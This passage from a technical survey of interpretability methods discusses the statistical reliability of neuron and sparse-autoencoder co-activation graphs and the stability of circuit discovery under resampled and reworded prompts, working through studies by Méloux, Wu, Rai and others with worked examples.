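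Many real neurons are silent most of the time, so unrelated neurons can correlate strongly by chance. Suppose each of the 3,072 neurons fires on just one of the 100 inputs, chosen at random. Any two of them have a 1% chance of firing on the same input, and if they do, their correlation is exactly 1. The graph would then have about 47,000 edges with a correlation of 1 between unrelated neurons. Spearman correlation would not help, since it is also 1 for these pairs.

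### Testing millions of pairs

The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 4.7 million pairs and 100 normally distributed inputs, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.53 to keep the chance of any false edge below 5%. An edge with a population correlation of 0.5 would then usually be missing. Bleher used a Bonferroni correction for his causal graphs and found that it sometimes removed edges, which considerably affected the links from groups of neurons.

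Most researchers can accept a few false edges if they know roughly how many there are. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false edges among those drawn. If 5,000 pairs pass a threshold that 176 would be expected to pass by chance, about 3.5% of the edges are false. If only 200 pass, most of the edges are probably false.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps this rate below a chosen level $q$, such as 5%. It starts from a p-value for each pair, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the neurons were unrelated. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

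$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and draws edges for the first $k$ pairs. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or to depend on one another in certain benign ways. Pairs that share a neuron may not meet that condition. A stricter version, which for 4.7 million pairs divides $q$ by about 16, works under any dependence.

This requires p-values that are accurate for neurons with very uneven activations, which a permutation test can provide. The researcher shuffles neuron B's activations across the inputs, which preserves B's distribution but removes any relation to neuron A, and then recalculates the correlation. Repeating this many times shows how often chance alone produces a correlation as strong as the observed one. For two neurons that each fire once in 100 inputs, about 1% of the shuffles would give a correlation of 1, so an edge based on a perfect correlation between them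 would no longer look remarkable.

A thousand shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.001, which is too coarse for testing millions of pairs. One solution is to shuffle each neuron's activations separately, record the strongest correlation anywhere in the shuffled graph, and repeat. If the threshold is set so that only 5% of these maxima exceed it, the chance of any false edge is at most about 5%.

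None of these corrections removes edges that come from the mix of inputs. In the balanced example, A and B have a population correlation of 0.5, so with enough data the edge passes every test. Shuffling only within each class addresses this, because the shuffled correlations then also centre on 0.5 and the test checks for any relation between the neurons beyond their shared preference for code.

In very large samples, even weak correlations are statistically significant. With 100,000 independent inputs, for example, a correlation of 0.02 remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. The researcher therefore still has to decide how strong a correlation must be to count as an edge.

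### Why tokens from one document belong together

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a researcher can easily collect activations on 100,000 of them. They are far from independent. A document about football contains many tokens about football, so a neuron that responds to sport will be active throughout it. If each document has $m$ tokens, the effective number of independent observations is roughly

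$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures how similar two tokens from one document are in what they contribute to the estimate. With 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each and a $\rho$ of only 0.1, the 100,000 tokens are worth about 990 independent ones. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 is then about 0.45 to 0.55. If one wrongly treats the tokens as independent, it appears to be 0.495 to 0.505.

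For the same reason, researchers who resample the data to estimate this uncertainty should draw whole documents. Drawing single tokens would spread every document over nearly all the new samples, making them much more alike than samples of fresh documents would be. A permutation test should also keep each document's tokens together, so the researcher can pair A's activations on one document with B's activations on another of the same length instead of shuffling tokens.

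Some graphs come from a single text. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) correlates neurons over the tokens of one passage, then trains a second model to predict from these correlations how well the language model does on that passage. This can work only if the correlations differ between passages, which would be a problem in most other work.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the corpus

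The choice of text corpus can change what a single neuron appears to respond to. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues used a common method for interpreting neurons, which is to look at the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly, and applied it to BERT in each of four corpora. For neuron 221, the top sentences from one corpus suggested a simple concept, but those from another suggested a different one. They concluded that such neurons encode something far more complex than one simple concept, and they found the same illusion in linear combinations of activations.

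Bolukbasi and colleagues give two reasons why the same direction in BERT's internal space can seem to represent different concepts in different corpora. First, similar sentences lie close together in that space, so the few sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Second, a common corpus covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so the sentences at the extreme differ from one corpus to another.

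This result is about the labels researchers give to nodes and isn't a direct measurement of edges. The few sentences that activate a neuron most are also the most changeable part of its behaviour, while its correlation with another neuron depends on the whole corpus and could be steadier. Still, a researcher who explains an edge by saying, for example, that both neurons respond to dates should check that explanation on a second corpus.

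Later researchers have found illusions in causal experiments too. *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal forum note, warns that the choice of dataset can make an average effect misleading. For example, if disabling a component raises a score by 1 on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is +0.2. In a dataset with the proportions reversed, it is −0.2.

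In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond to the claim that patching only part of a layer's activation space can mislead. They argue that the definition of an illusion behind this claim also rejects intuitive, desirable explanations, and that the illusions seen in practice were artifacts of how Makelov et al. trained and evaluated the method. This dispute is about interventions and doesn't bear on whether a neuron's apparent meaning depends on the corpus.

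### Graphs of sparse-autoencoder features

Many researchers have since moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a second network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) note in *The Geometry of Concepts* that these features tend to activate in more consistent contexts than neurons do. That should make a graph's nodes easier to label, but how often two features activate together still depends on the text.

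Li and colleagues built one of the larger co-occurrence graphs. They ran Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google, on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a collection that includes code, scientific papers and chat logs. Their SAE had about 16,000 features. They counted two features as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same 256-token block, and they took at most four blocks from each document, which limits the influence of any one document. Their main measure was the phi coefficient, the Pearson correlation of two yes/no variables.

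They then grouped the features into "lobes". With two lobes, one was active mostly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for scientific papers and one for short messages or dialogue. The lobe for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures of co-occurrence they tried.

One would expect this from a mixture of document types. Suppose two features each fire in 40% of code blocks and 2% of other blocks, independently within each type. Their phi coefficient is 0.22 if half of the blocks are code, 0.06 if 1% are, and 0 if all are. The lobes may therefore depend heavily on the composition of The Pile, and Li and colleagues used documents from the same collection to identify each lobe's speciality.

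They found that features in the same lobe also tend to point in similar directions in the model's activation space. This result doesn't depend on the analysed documents alone, because the SAE had fixed those directions before the analysis began. The agreement between lobes and directions was 954 standard deviations above what randomly permuted labels gave, so the lobes do correspond to something in the model and its SAE. This supports the coarse grouping, but an individual edge could still appear or disappear if the corpus changed.

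The size of the text unit also affects the graph. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds graphs from one textbook at the level of sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters. Suppose each feature appears independently in 2% of sentences. Two features would then share one sentence in 2,500, but each would appear in 98% of 200-sentence chapters, so any two would appear together in nearly every chapter. The researchers reduce this clutter by first removing features outside the domain of interest.

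Other recent graphs vary in what an edge means. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) draws arrows from general features to more specific ones that occur with them, so its edges resemble approximate implications. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026) gives every feature its own graph, whose nodes are the tokens found near its strong activations. The resulting clusters of features were stable when the researchers changed random seeds and graph settings, but both tests used the same corpus, a synthetic mixture of several kinds of text.

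This work seems to lack a direct comparison between corpora. Such a comparison would require one model and one SAE, graphs from at least two kinds of text, and a second sample of each kind to show how much the edges vary between samples of the same kind. Training a new SAE for each corpus would confuse the comparison, because the SAEs might learn different features and the graphs would then have different nodes. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) observes that features often co-occur heavily when the data mix several concepts, and finds that its training method recovers the true features reliably only if co-occurrence stays below a certain level.

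## Repeating circuit discovery on resampled inputs

For circuits, unlike co-activation graphs, researchers have directly measured how much the result depends on the sample. They repeat circuit discovery on many sets of inputs and compare the edges. Méloux and colleagues (ICML 2026) did this for edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation to activation patching, and mainly for its refined version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

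### Edge scores from gradients

Write $a_e(x)$ for the activation that edge $e$ delivers when the model runs on input $x$, and $M$ for the output measure, such as the lead of "is" over "are". Exact patching scores an edge on one pair of inputs by delivering the corrupted activation in a clean run:

$$S(e,x,x') = M\big(x \text{ with } a_e(x') \text{ in place of } a_e(x)\big) - M(x).$$

Its average over the input distribution is the population score $\mu_e$. Exact patching needs a separate run for every edge. EAP estimates all the scores from two forward runs and one backward pass, which gives the gradient of $M$ with respect to every activation at once:

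$$S_{\text{EAP}}(e,x,x') = \big[a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big] \cdot \frac{\partial M(x)}{\partial a_e}.$$

The first factor is how far patching would move the activation, and the second is how fast $M$ changes as the activation starts to move. An activation here is a list of numbers, so the dot means multiplying the two factors entry by entry and adding up the products.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses a gradient to estimate the effect of patching an edge, which works well only if the metric $M$ changes almost linearly with the activation $a$. Suppose $M = \min(a, 1)$, where $a$ is 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching lowers $M$ from 1 to 0, so the exact score is −1. But the gradient of $M$ at $a = 3$ is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

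EAP-IG moves the input gradually from clean to corrupted and averages the gradient along the way. This is possible because the model turns each token into a list of numbers, an embedding, and one can take a point partway between two embeddings. With $z_\alpha = x + \alpha(x' - x)$ for the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along,

$$S_{\text{IG}}(e,x,x') = \big[a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big] \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(z_\alpha)}{\partial a_e}\, d\alpha.$$

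If $a$ falls steadily from 3 to 0 in the example, the gradient is 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third. Its average is 1/3, and −3 × 1/3 gives the correct score of −1.

### The experiment

Méloux and colleagues used three tasks. The first was completing a sentence with the right name, and the second was subject–verb agreement, with two-word prompts such as "The worker" and "The workers". The third, greater-than, used prompts like "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11", which the model should continue with a number above 42. In the corrupted version, the first year ends in 01, so almost any number would be correct. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer and larger model from Meta) and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions.

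To select a circuit, they started with the 30 edges that had the largest absolute scores. If these contained no path from the input to the output, they added more edges, up to 2,000, until there was one. On the original datasets, with standard settings, the resulting circuits have only 1 to 26 edges, presumably because edges that aren't on a path drop out.

They then varied the inputs in several ways, including the bootstrap. To make a bootstrap dataset from $n$ pairs, one draws a pair at random, puts it back, and repeats until the new dataset also has $n$ pairs. Some pairs then occur several times and others not at all. The original dataset stands in for the population, so the differences among bootstrap datasets are meant to approximate the differences among fresh samples. In the earlier table with pairs for "book", "key" and "dog", the sample with "book" twice and no "dog" was a bootstrap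 dataset. Of the 27 equally likely ways to draw three pairs from that table, 7 replace edge B with edge C in the circuit, and another 3 leave the two tied.

Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets, generated new datasets for the same task, and separately paraphrased the prompts. For each kind of change, they report the average Jaccard index over pairs of circuits. They also report the circuit error, which is the share of inputs on which a circuit's prediction differs from the full model's. They measured this error on the same inputs they used to find the circuit.

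Even before any selection, EAP scores vary more from one input to the next than exact scores do. The standard deviation of EAP scores was often larger than their mean, while for exact patching it was about half the mean. The number of inputs needed for a given relative precision grows with the square of the ratio of standard deviation to mean, so an EAP score with a ratio of 1 needs four times as many inputs as an exact score with a ratio of 0.5. The ratio can exaggerate the problem when an edge helps on some inputs and hurts on others, because the mean is then close to zero and the ratio is huge, even if all the edge's effects are small.

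### Results

The coefficient of variation (CV) in this table is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

| Change to the inputs | Mean Jaccard index | CV | Mean circuit error | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.335 | 0.440 | 0.123 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.132 | 0.300 | 0.094 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.131 | 0.150 | 0.134 |

If two circuits have the same size, an index of 0.561 means they share 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.790 means they share 88%.

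The paraphrasing row isn't directly comparable with the others. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, so that row averages over five combinations of model and task instead of eight. Over the same five combinations, the mean Jaccard index is 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.75 for new datasets, so paraphrasing changed the circuits slightly less than new datasets did. The circuit error for paraphrasing is low mostly because it excludes the agreement task, on which the Llama circuits do very badly. Without that task, the mean error for new datasets falls from 0.30 to 0.16.

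The full results for the bootstrap and for new datasets are more informative than the averages. The number of edges refers to the circuit found on the original dataset.

| Task and model | Edges | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, new datasets | Error, bootstrap | Error, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama | 21 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-than, Llama Instruct | 16 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
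| Names, Llama | 7 | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Names, Llama Instruct | 7 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Names, GPT-2 small | 20 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement, Llama | 26 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama Instruct | 25 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The perfectly stable circuit in the last row has only one edge. A single edge can connect input to output only by skipping every attention head and MLP block, so we can learn very little from this circuit about how GPT-2 small handles agreement.

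Méloux and colleagues note that GPT-2 small has more stable circuits with lower error than the Llama models, and they suggest that circuit discovery may be harder in larger models. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from one small model and two versions of one larger model. The Llama circuits may instead do worse because a couple of dozen edges are too few to reproduce a larger model's behaviour. On the agreement task, their predictions differ from the full model's on about three quarters of the inputs or more, so even the stable parts of these circuits don't explain the behaviour well.

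### Why the bootstrap looks worst

Taken at face value, the results mean that resampling the existing inputs changes a circuit more than replacing them all with new ones. Méloux and colleagues interpret the bootstrap result as a sign that EAP-IG is very sensitive to the particular sample. But new datasets also contain different inputs, so this sensitivity should lower both indices.

Duplicates shouldn't make average scores differ more between two bootstrap datasets than between two fresh samples of size $n$, although they are an obvious possible cause of disagreement. Each pair has a probability of $(1 - 1/n)^n$, or about 37%, of never being drawn, so a bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct pairs. It estimates the population about as well as a fresh sample half its size. However, two bootstrap datasets share the part of their error that comes from the original dataset,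 and this part cancels when they are compared. The remaining difference is typically the same as between two fresh samples.

For edges near the cutoff, though, the bootstrap can overstate or understate how stable their selection is. If two edges have the same population score, two fresh samples will agree on which edge ranks higher half of the time. Two bootstrap datasets will agree two thirds of the time, because both inherit the chance separation between the edges in the original dataset. If the population gap is instead twice its standard error, two fresh samples agree 96% of the time and two bootstrap datasets 89%, since the gap may be smaller in the original dataset. (Both calculations assume normally distributed errors.) This effect could make circuits with clearly separated scores look somewhat less stable under the bootstrap, but it seems too weak to turn 0.86 into 0.39.

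A single edge changes the Jaccard index more when circuits are small. Two seven-edge circuits have an index of 0.75 if they differ in one edge and 0.56 if they differ in two, while two 100-edge circuits that differ in one edge have an index of 0.98. The selection rule may make these changes larger. If the top 30 edges contain a path on one sample but not on another, the second circuit could have many more edges, and the index is only 0.2 when a seven-edge circuit lies inside a 35-edge one. For the name task in Llama, the bootstrap indices have a mean of 0.39 and a standard deviation of 0.33, which suggests that some pairs of circuits were nearly identical while others had almost nothing in common. Méloux and colleagues saw several separate peaks in the distribution for GPT-2 small and suspect that the method finds one of several distinct circuits, each stable in itself. Jumps in circuit size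 could also produce such peaks. Neither explanation accounts for the much better results on new datasets, unless the circuits from the original datasets are especially small or ambiguous.

Judging from the breakdown, the two rows most likely differ because they use different data. For the name and greater-than tasks, Méloux and colleagues took an existing dataset from Hanna and colleagues and generated new ones with separate programs. The bootstrap resamples the original dataset, so it would inherit any peculiarity of that dataset. The circuit errors fit this explanation. On the name task, Llama's circuit has an error of 0.65 on the original dataset before any resampling, almost the same as the bootstrap figure of 0.66, but its error on the generated datasets is 0.15. The bootstrap therefore doesn't cause the high error. For agreement, the only data source they name is a generator, and the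 bootstrap and new datasets have similar errors. The gaps in the Jaccard index are also smaller on that task, at 0.14, 0.08 and 0, compared with 0.18 to 0.47 on the other two.

A difference in dataset size could also contribute. Méloux and colleagues do not report how many inputs each dataset contains. If the original dataset had a quarter as many inputs as each generated one, its sampling error would be twice as large.

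The share of distinct inputs and the jumps in the index follow from arithmetic, but how much either contributes to the gap is conjecture, and so is the role of the data source. Bootstrapping one of the generated datasets would directly test whether the data source matters. Drawing random halves of a dataset without replacement could test whether duplicates matter, because the halves contain no duplicates but their averages vary as much as bootstrap averages do.

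### How the number of inputs affects the circuit

Take two edges with population scores of 1.0 and 0.9 that compete for the last place in a circuit. Suppose each score has a standard deviation equal to its mean, as is common with EAP, and that the errors are independent. The estimated gap between them then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1.0^2 + 0.9^2}{n}} = \frac{1.35}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 100 inputs, the standard error of the difference is 0.135, which is larger than the true gap of 0.1, and the two edges are ranked in the wrong order in about 23% of samples. With 1,000 inputs, this happens in about 1% of samples. If the standard deviations were only half the means, as with exact patching, it would happen in 7% of samples with 100 inputs.

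The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since both scores are computed from the same inputs. If both edges score high on the same inputs, part of the error cancels in the difference between their scores. With a correlation of 0.5, the order reverses in about 15% of samples of 100. If one edge tends to score high on inputs where the other scores low, the errors are negatively correlated and reversals become more frequent.

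The closer two scores are, the more inputs it takes to rank them reliably. Keeping reversals below 5% takes about 490 inputs for scores of 1.0 and 0.9, but about 54,000 for scores of 1.00 and 0.99. A circuit of realistic size will probably have a few such near-ties at its boundary, so even a large dataset is unlikely to give a Jaccard index of exactly 1.

In the whole circuit, the edges whose inclusion is uncertain are roughly those with scores within one standard error of the cutoff. If scores are spread fairly evenly there, the number of uncertain edges shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The earlier pair of 100-edge circuits shared 80 edges, for an index of 0.67. With four times as many inputs, they would share about 90, for an index of 0.82, and with 100 times as many, about 98, for an index of 0.96. By the same rule, raising the bootstrap average from 0.561 to 0.8 would take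 about six times as many inputs, if all the disagreement were due to sampling.

### Conductance as an alternative to integrated gradients

Some of the instability may come from the way EAP-IG scores edges. This is the reply of Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. They propose conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which costs about as much to run as EAP-IG and weights the gradients differently:

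$$S_{\text{cond}}(e,x,x') = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M(z_\alpha)}{\partial a_e} \cdot \frac{d\,a_e(z_\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha.$$

EAP-IG averages the gradient evenly over the path and multiplies the result by the total change in the activation. Conductance multiplies the gradient at each point by the change in the activation at that point. On a computer, both integrals become sums over $K$ small steps. If $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$ and $a^k$ the activation there,

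$$S_{\text{IG}} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \cdot \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}, \qquad S_{\text{cond}} \approx \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \cdot \left(a^{k+1} - a^k\right).$$

The two agree if the activation changes at a constant rate. It usually doesn't, because the input passes through nonlinear layers before it reaches the edge.

Wu and colleagues construct an example in which the difference reverses the order of two edges. In their example, an input changes from 0 to 3 and affects the output through two branches, whose contributions add up.

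| Part of the path | Change in activation 1 | Gradient 1 | Change in activation 2 | Gradient 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch 1 changes the output by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, and branch 2 changes it by 1. Conductance gives exactly these scores. Integrated gradients spreads the total change in activation 1, which is 5/3, evenly over the path. It therefore credits branch 1 with movement that happened where the gradient was zero, and gives it a score of 5/3 × 2/3 = 10/9. Branch 2 still gets 1, so the less important branch ranks higher. (The paper prints both of these scores three times too large, which doesn't affect their order.)

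Additive order preservation fails here. When an output is a sum of separate branches, this property requires that if patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, the first branch gets the larger absolute score. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always has this property. Within one branch, the gradient times a small change in the activation equals the resulting small change in that branch's contribution, so adding up the steps gives the branch's full effect.

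A transformer is only partly a sum of branches, because later layers process the running total nonlinearly. Wu and colleagues argue that a good score should at least be correct for sums, and that any function behaves like a sum when the changes are small.

The theorem also concerns the accuracy of a score and has no direct implications for how much the score varies between samples. A method could rank two edges wrongly in the same way on every sample and still produce perfectly stable circuits. Whether conductance makes circuits more stable therefore has to be tested experimentally.

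Wu and colleagues used the same three tasks with GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, and two Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. From a dataset of roughly 10,000 inputs per task, they drew four subsamples of 1,000 without replacement, found a circuit on each, and computed the Jaccard index for each of the six pairs of circuits. They repeated this for a range of circuit sizes and separately for each template, because they had found that different templates activate different circuits.

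Overlap was higher with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or about equal. The paper shows the overlaps as curves and gives no single average, so the size of the improvement is hard to summarise. The six indices compare pairs drawn from only four circuits, so each circuit enters three comparisons and the spread of the indices is an imprecise guide to the uncertainty. CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's, so CEAP's stability does not come from always choosing the same irrelevant edges.

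Wu and colleagues believe that CEAP is more stable because it identifies important edges in a more principled way, and they describe EAP-IG as a noisy version of CEAP. That is plausible, since the error in integrated gradients depends on how each activation moves along the path and so differs from input to input. But if CEAP were more stable only because it ranks edges better, one might also expect its circuits to be more faithful, and they found no consistent gain in faithfulness. They suggest that patching the excluded edges takes the network off the paths along which the scores were computed, causing errors large enough to hide CEAP's advantage.

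The experiment by Wu and colleagues is more like the new-dataset condition in the work of Méloux and colleagues than the bootstrap, so it can't show why the bootstrap results looked so bad. The circuits also differ greatly in size. Wu and colleagues describe two agreement circuits in GPT-2 small, each for a single prompt, with 712 and 754 edges, whereas the one that Méloux and colleagues study has only one edge.

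### Similar overlap in image models

Circuits in image models also vary between samples, even with a method that patches edges directly without using gradients. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for the edges that vision transformers need to recognise a given class of object, such as zebras. They found each circuit using 128 images that the model classified correctly. To corrupt each image, they cut out the object and used another model to fill the gap with plausible background.

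The method starts with the whole graph and tests one edge at a time. If replacing the edge's activation with the corrupted one barely lowers the score for the right class, the method permanently removes the edge. Each test therefore depends on the earlier removals. If two edges do the same job, the method can remove whichever it tests first, but must then keep the other. A small change in the images could affect an early decision and, through it, later ones.

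Circuits found for the same class on different samples had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8. They shared a core of edges but differed in the rest, and they were clearly more similar to one another than to circuits for other classes. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to redundancy in the model, meaning that several partly overlapping circuits can perform the same function. They suggest treating circuit discovery as producing a distribution over plausible circuits, as do Méloux and colleagues.

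With only 128 images, sampling error could explain an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, as could redundancy. Larger datasets could help distinguish the two. If sampling error is responsible, the overlap should rise toward 1 as researchers add images, but if two routes are interchangeable and nearly tied, the choice between them could remain close to arbitrary even with thousands of images.

### A minimum Jaccard index of 0.8

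Méloux and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report its average Jaccard index and the variation in its circuit error under the bootstrap. They tentatively propose a minimum of 0.8 for the index. Of their eight combinations of model and task, only agreement in GPT-2 small, whose circuit has one edge, reaches this minimum under the bootstrap.

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.8 share 89% of their edges. This threshold can be stricter for small circuits. Two circuits of seven edges must be identical to meet it, because a single different edge lowers the index to 0.75. Circuits of 20 edges can differ in two, and circuits of 100 edges can differ in 11. A researcher could therefore meet the threshold more easily by choosing a larger circuit, even if the additional edges contribute little to the behaviour.

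Circuits that meet the guideline also need a separate check of faithfulness. With new datasets, the agreement circuits in Llama-3.2-1B reach an index of 0.80 but disagree with the full model on 77% of the inputs. Functionally equivalent circuits can fall below 0.8, and rejecting them for that reason would be a mistake, although a researcher who found only one of them should not present it as the only mechanism.

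An index of 0.8 seems reasonable as a warning threshold. A circuit that falls below it on resampled inputs probably includes edges that another sample would have left out, and readers should know that before they interpret individual edges. But the index depends too much on circuit size and the number of inputs for 0.8 to serve as a pass mark. Reporting both alongside the index would help, as would repeating the analysis with four times as many inputs. If sampling error is the main problem, the share of edges on which the circuits disagree should then fall by about half.

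## The same task in different wording

Resampling changes the words in a set of prompts but usually keeps their templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for different words, such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" for subject–verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing the prompts changed circuits no more than drawing new datasets did, with a mean Jaccard index of 0.799. But Wu and colleagues, who proposed the conductance method, conclude that different templates activate different circuits. Because the number of possible templates is unlimited, they doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, mainly because Méloux and colleagues averaged edge scores over many prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared prompts one at a time.

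### One circuit for each prompt

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts per task, written in different templates, and found a separate circuit for every prompt. For each prompt, they ranked all the edges by absolute score. They then plotted the rankings on a plane with UMAP, which places similar rankings close together. They also calculated the Jaccard index for every pair of circuits, using a circuit size at which faithfulness differed from its ideal value of 1 by less than 0.2 on average.

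For agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates form two groups. Circuits overlap substantially within each group but share almost no edges across groups. The same groups appear as separate clusters on the UMAP plane, but UMAP can exaggerate the gaps between clusters, so the Jaccard indices are stronger evidence. They also include a baseline that many studies lack, the similarity between circuits for prompts from the same template, which differ only in their words. These circuits were very similar in most cases, so sampling noise alone cannot explain the split.

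Part of the split may come from the position of the noun that determines the verb. In the clean prompt "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, and the corrupted version only changes it to "parents". The model predicts the verb from the last word, so no attention head has to bring the noun's number from elsewhere. Another prompt, "The senators like to watch television shows and", ends in "and" in both its clean and corrupted versions. At least one attention head has to carry the number forward from the start of the sentence, so the circuit needs edges that the first prompt doesn't require. Wu and colleagues used fifteen sentence patterns, each in a singular and a plural version. These include both kinds of prompt, so the templates vary the grammar as well as the wording. Wu and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and it may not account for the whole split.

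They repeated the experiment on the name task and greater-than, using both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In every combination, they found that circuits depended on the template, though some results are harder to interpret. On the name task in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 edges, about 20% of the total, missed the faithfulness target. For greater-than, the circuits for nine of the templates formed a continuum rather than separate clusters, and circuits within a template were not especially similar. These templates appear to differ only in the tens digit of the year, which is content rather than wording.

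### Overlap in weight-sparse models

If a model had far fewer connections, it might have to use one circuit for all templates. Wu and colleagues tested this on weight-sparse transformers, models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. The models write code, so the tasks were closing a string with the matching quotation mark and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif" in Python. Each circuit contained about 5.2% of the edges, a size at which two random circuits would have a Jaccard index of about 0.03. The table gives the mean index for pairs of prompts from different templates.

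| Model | Quotation marks | else/elif |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 14.8 million nonzero weights | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Dense, similar test loss to the 3.7 million model | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Overlap between templates rises as the number of nonzero weights falls, but so does overlap between the circuits for the two tasks. The sparsest models may therefore be reusing the same few components for everything, which would raise the overlap index without merging the templates' circuits. Overlap between templates in the dense model also matches or exceeds that in most of the sparse ones. In models that limited the number of active neurons as well as nonzero weights, overlap between templates was lower still, at 0.21 to 0.26 for quotation marks. Wu and colleagues conclude that sparsity doesn't solve the problem.

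### What averaging hides

Most circuits in the literature come from edge scores averaged over a dataset with several templates. Suppose that edge 1 matters only on template A, edge 2 only on template B, and edge 3 moderately on both:

| Edge | Score on A | Score on B | Average, 90% A | Average, 50% A | Average, 10% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
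| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A rule that keeps two edges gives the circuit {1, 3} when 90% of the prompts follow template A, and {2, 3} when 10% do. These circuits share one edge out of three, so their Jaccard index is 1/3, even though the model processes each prompt the same way in both datasets. Adding prompts in the same proportions would not change either circuit.

Averaging can also make a circuit look more stable than it is. If two researchers both collect datasets with 90% template A, they will both report {1, 3}, which omits edge 2, the most important edge on template B. If the circuit can have three edges, every mix in the table gives {1, 2, 3}, which would work on both templates, although no single prompt uses all three edges.

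Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, produced this last effect in real models by mixing whole tasks. One mixture consisted half of additions such as "10 + 50 =" and half of entity-binding prompts, which list objects in boxes and ask what a given box contains. They found circuits with EAP-IG in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on each task:

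| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on the mixture does at least as well on each task as the circuit found on that task alone. Of its edges, 28% also occur in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who used only the mixture would see a highly faithful circuit and could easily mistake two mechanisms for one.

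Rai and colleagues propose clustering prompts with similar edge scores before averaging, without using any labels, and then finding one circuit for each cluster. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about which prompts the model processes differently, and test them by checking whether each circuit is faithful to some groups of prompts and not to others.

### Prompt families in the name task

The split between templates could still be a product of patching, since each template comes with its own corrupted prompt. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid this problem with a method that needs only the original prompt. They trace a circuit backwards from the output:

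1. Pick an attention head that contributes to the answer, and the pair of words between which it moves information.
2. Split the output of every earlier component at those words into the directions to which the head is sensitive.
3. Remove these pieces one at a time, the most influential first, until the head's attention to the chosen word falls below a threshold.
4. Draw an edge for each piece removed, then repeat the procedure for the earlier heads that these edges come from.

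An edge in this graph therefore records the two components it connects and the direction that carries the information. Franco and colleagues call this information a signal. The method explains why heads attend where they do, but it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal.

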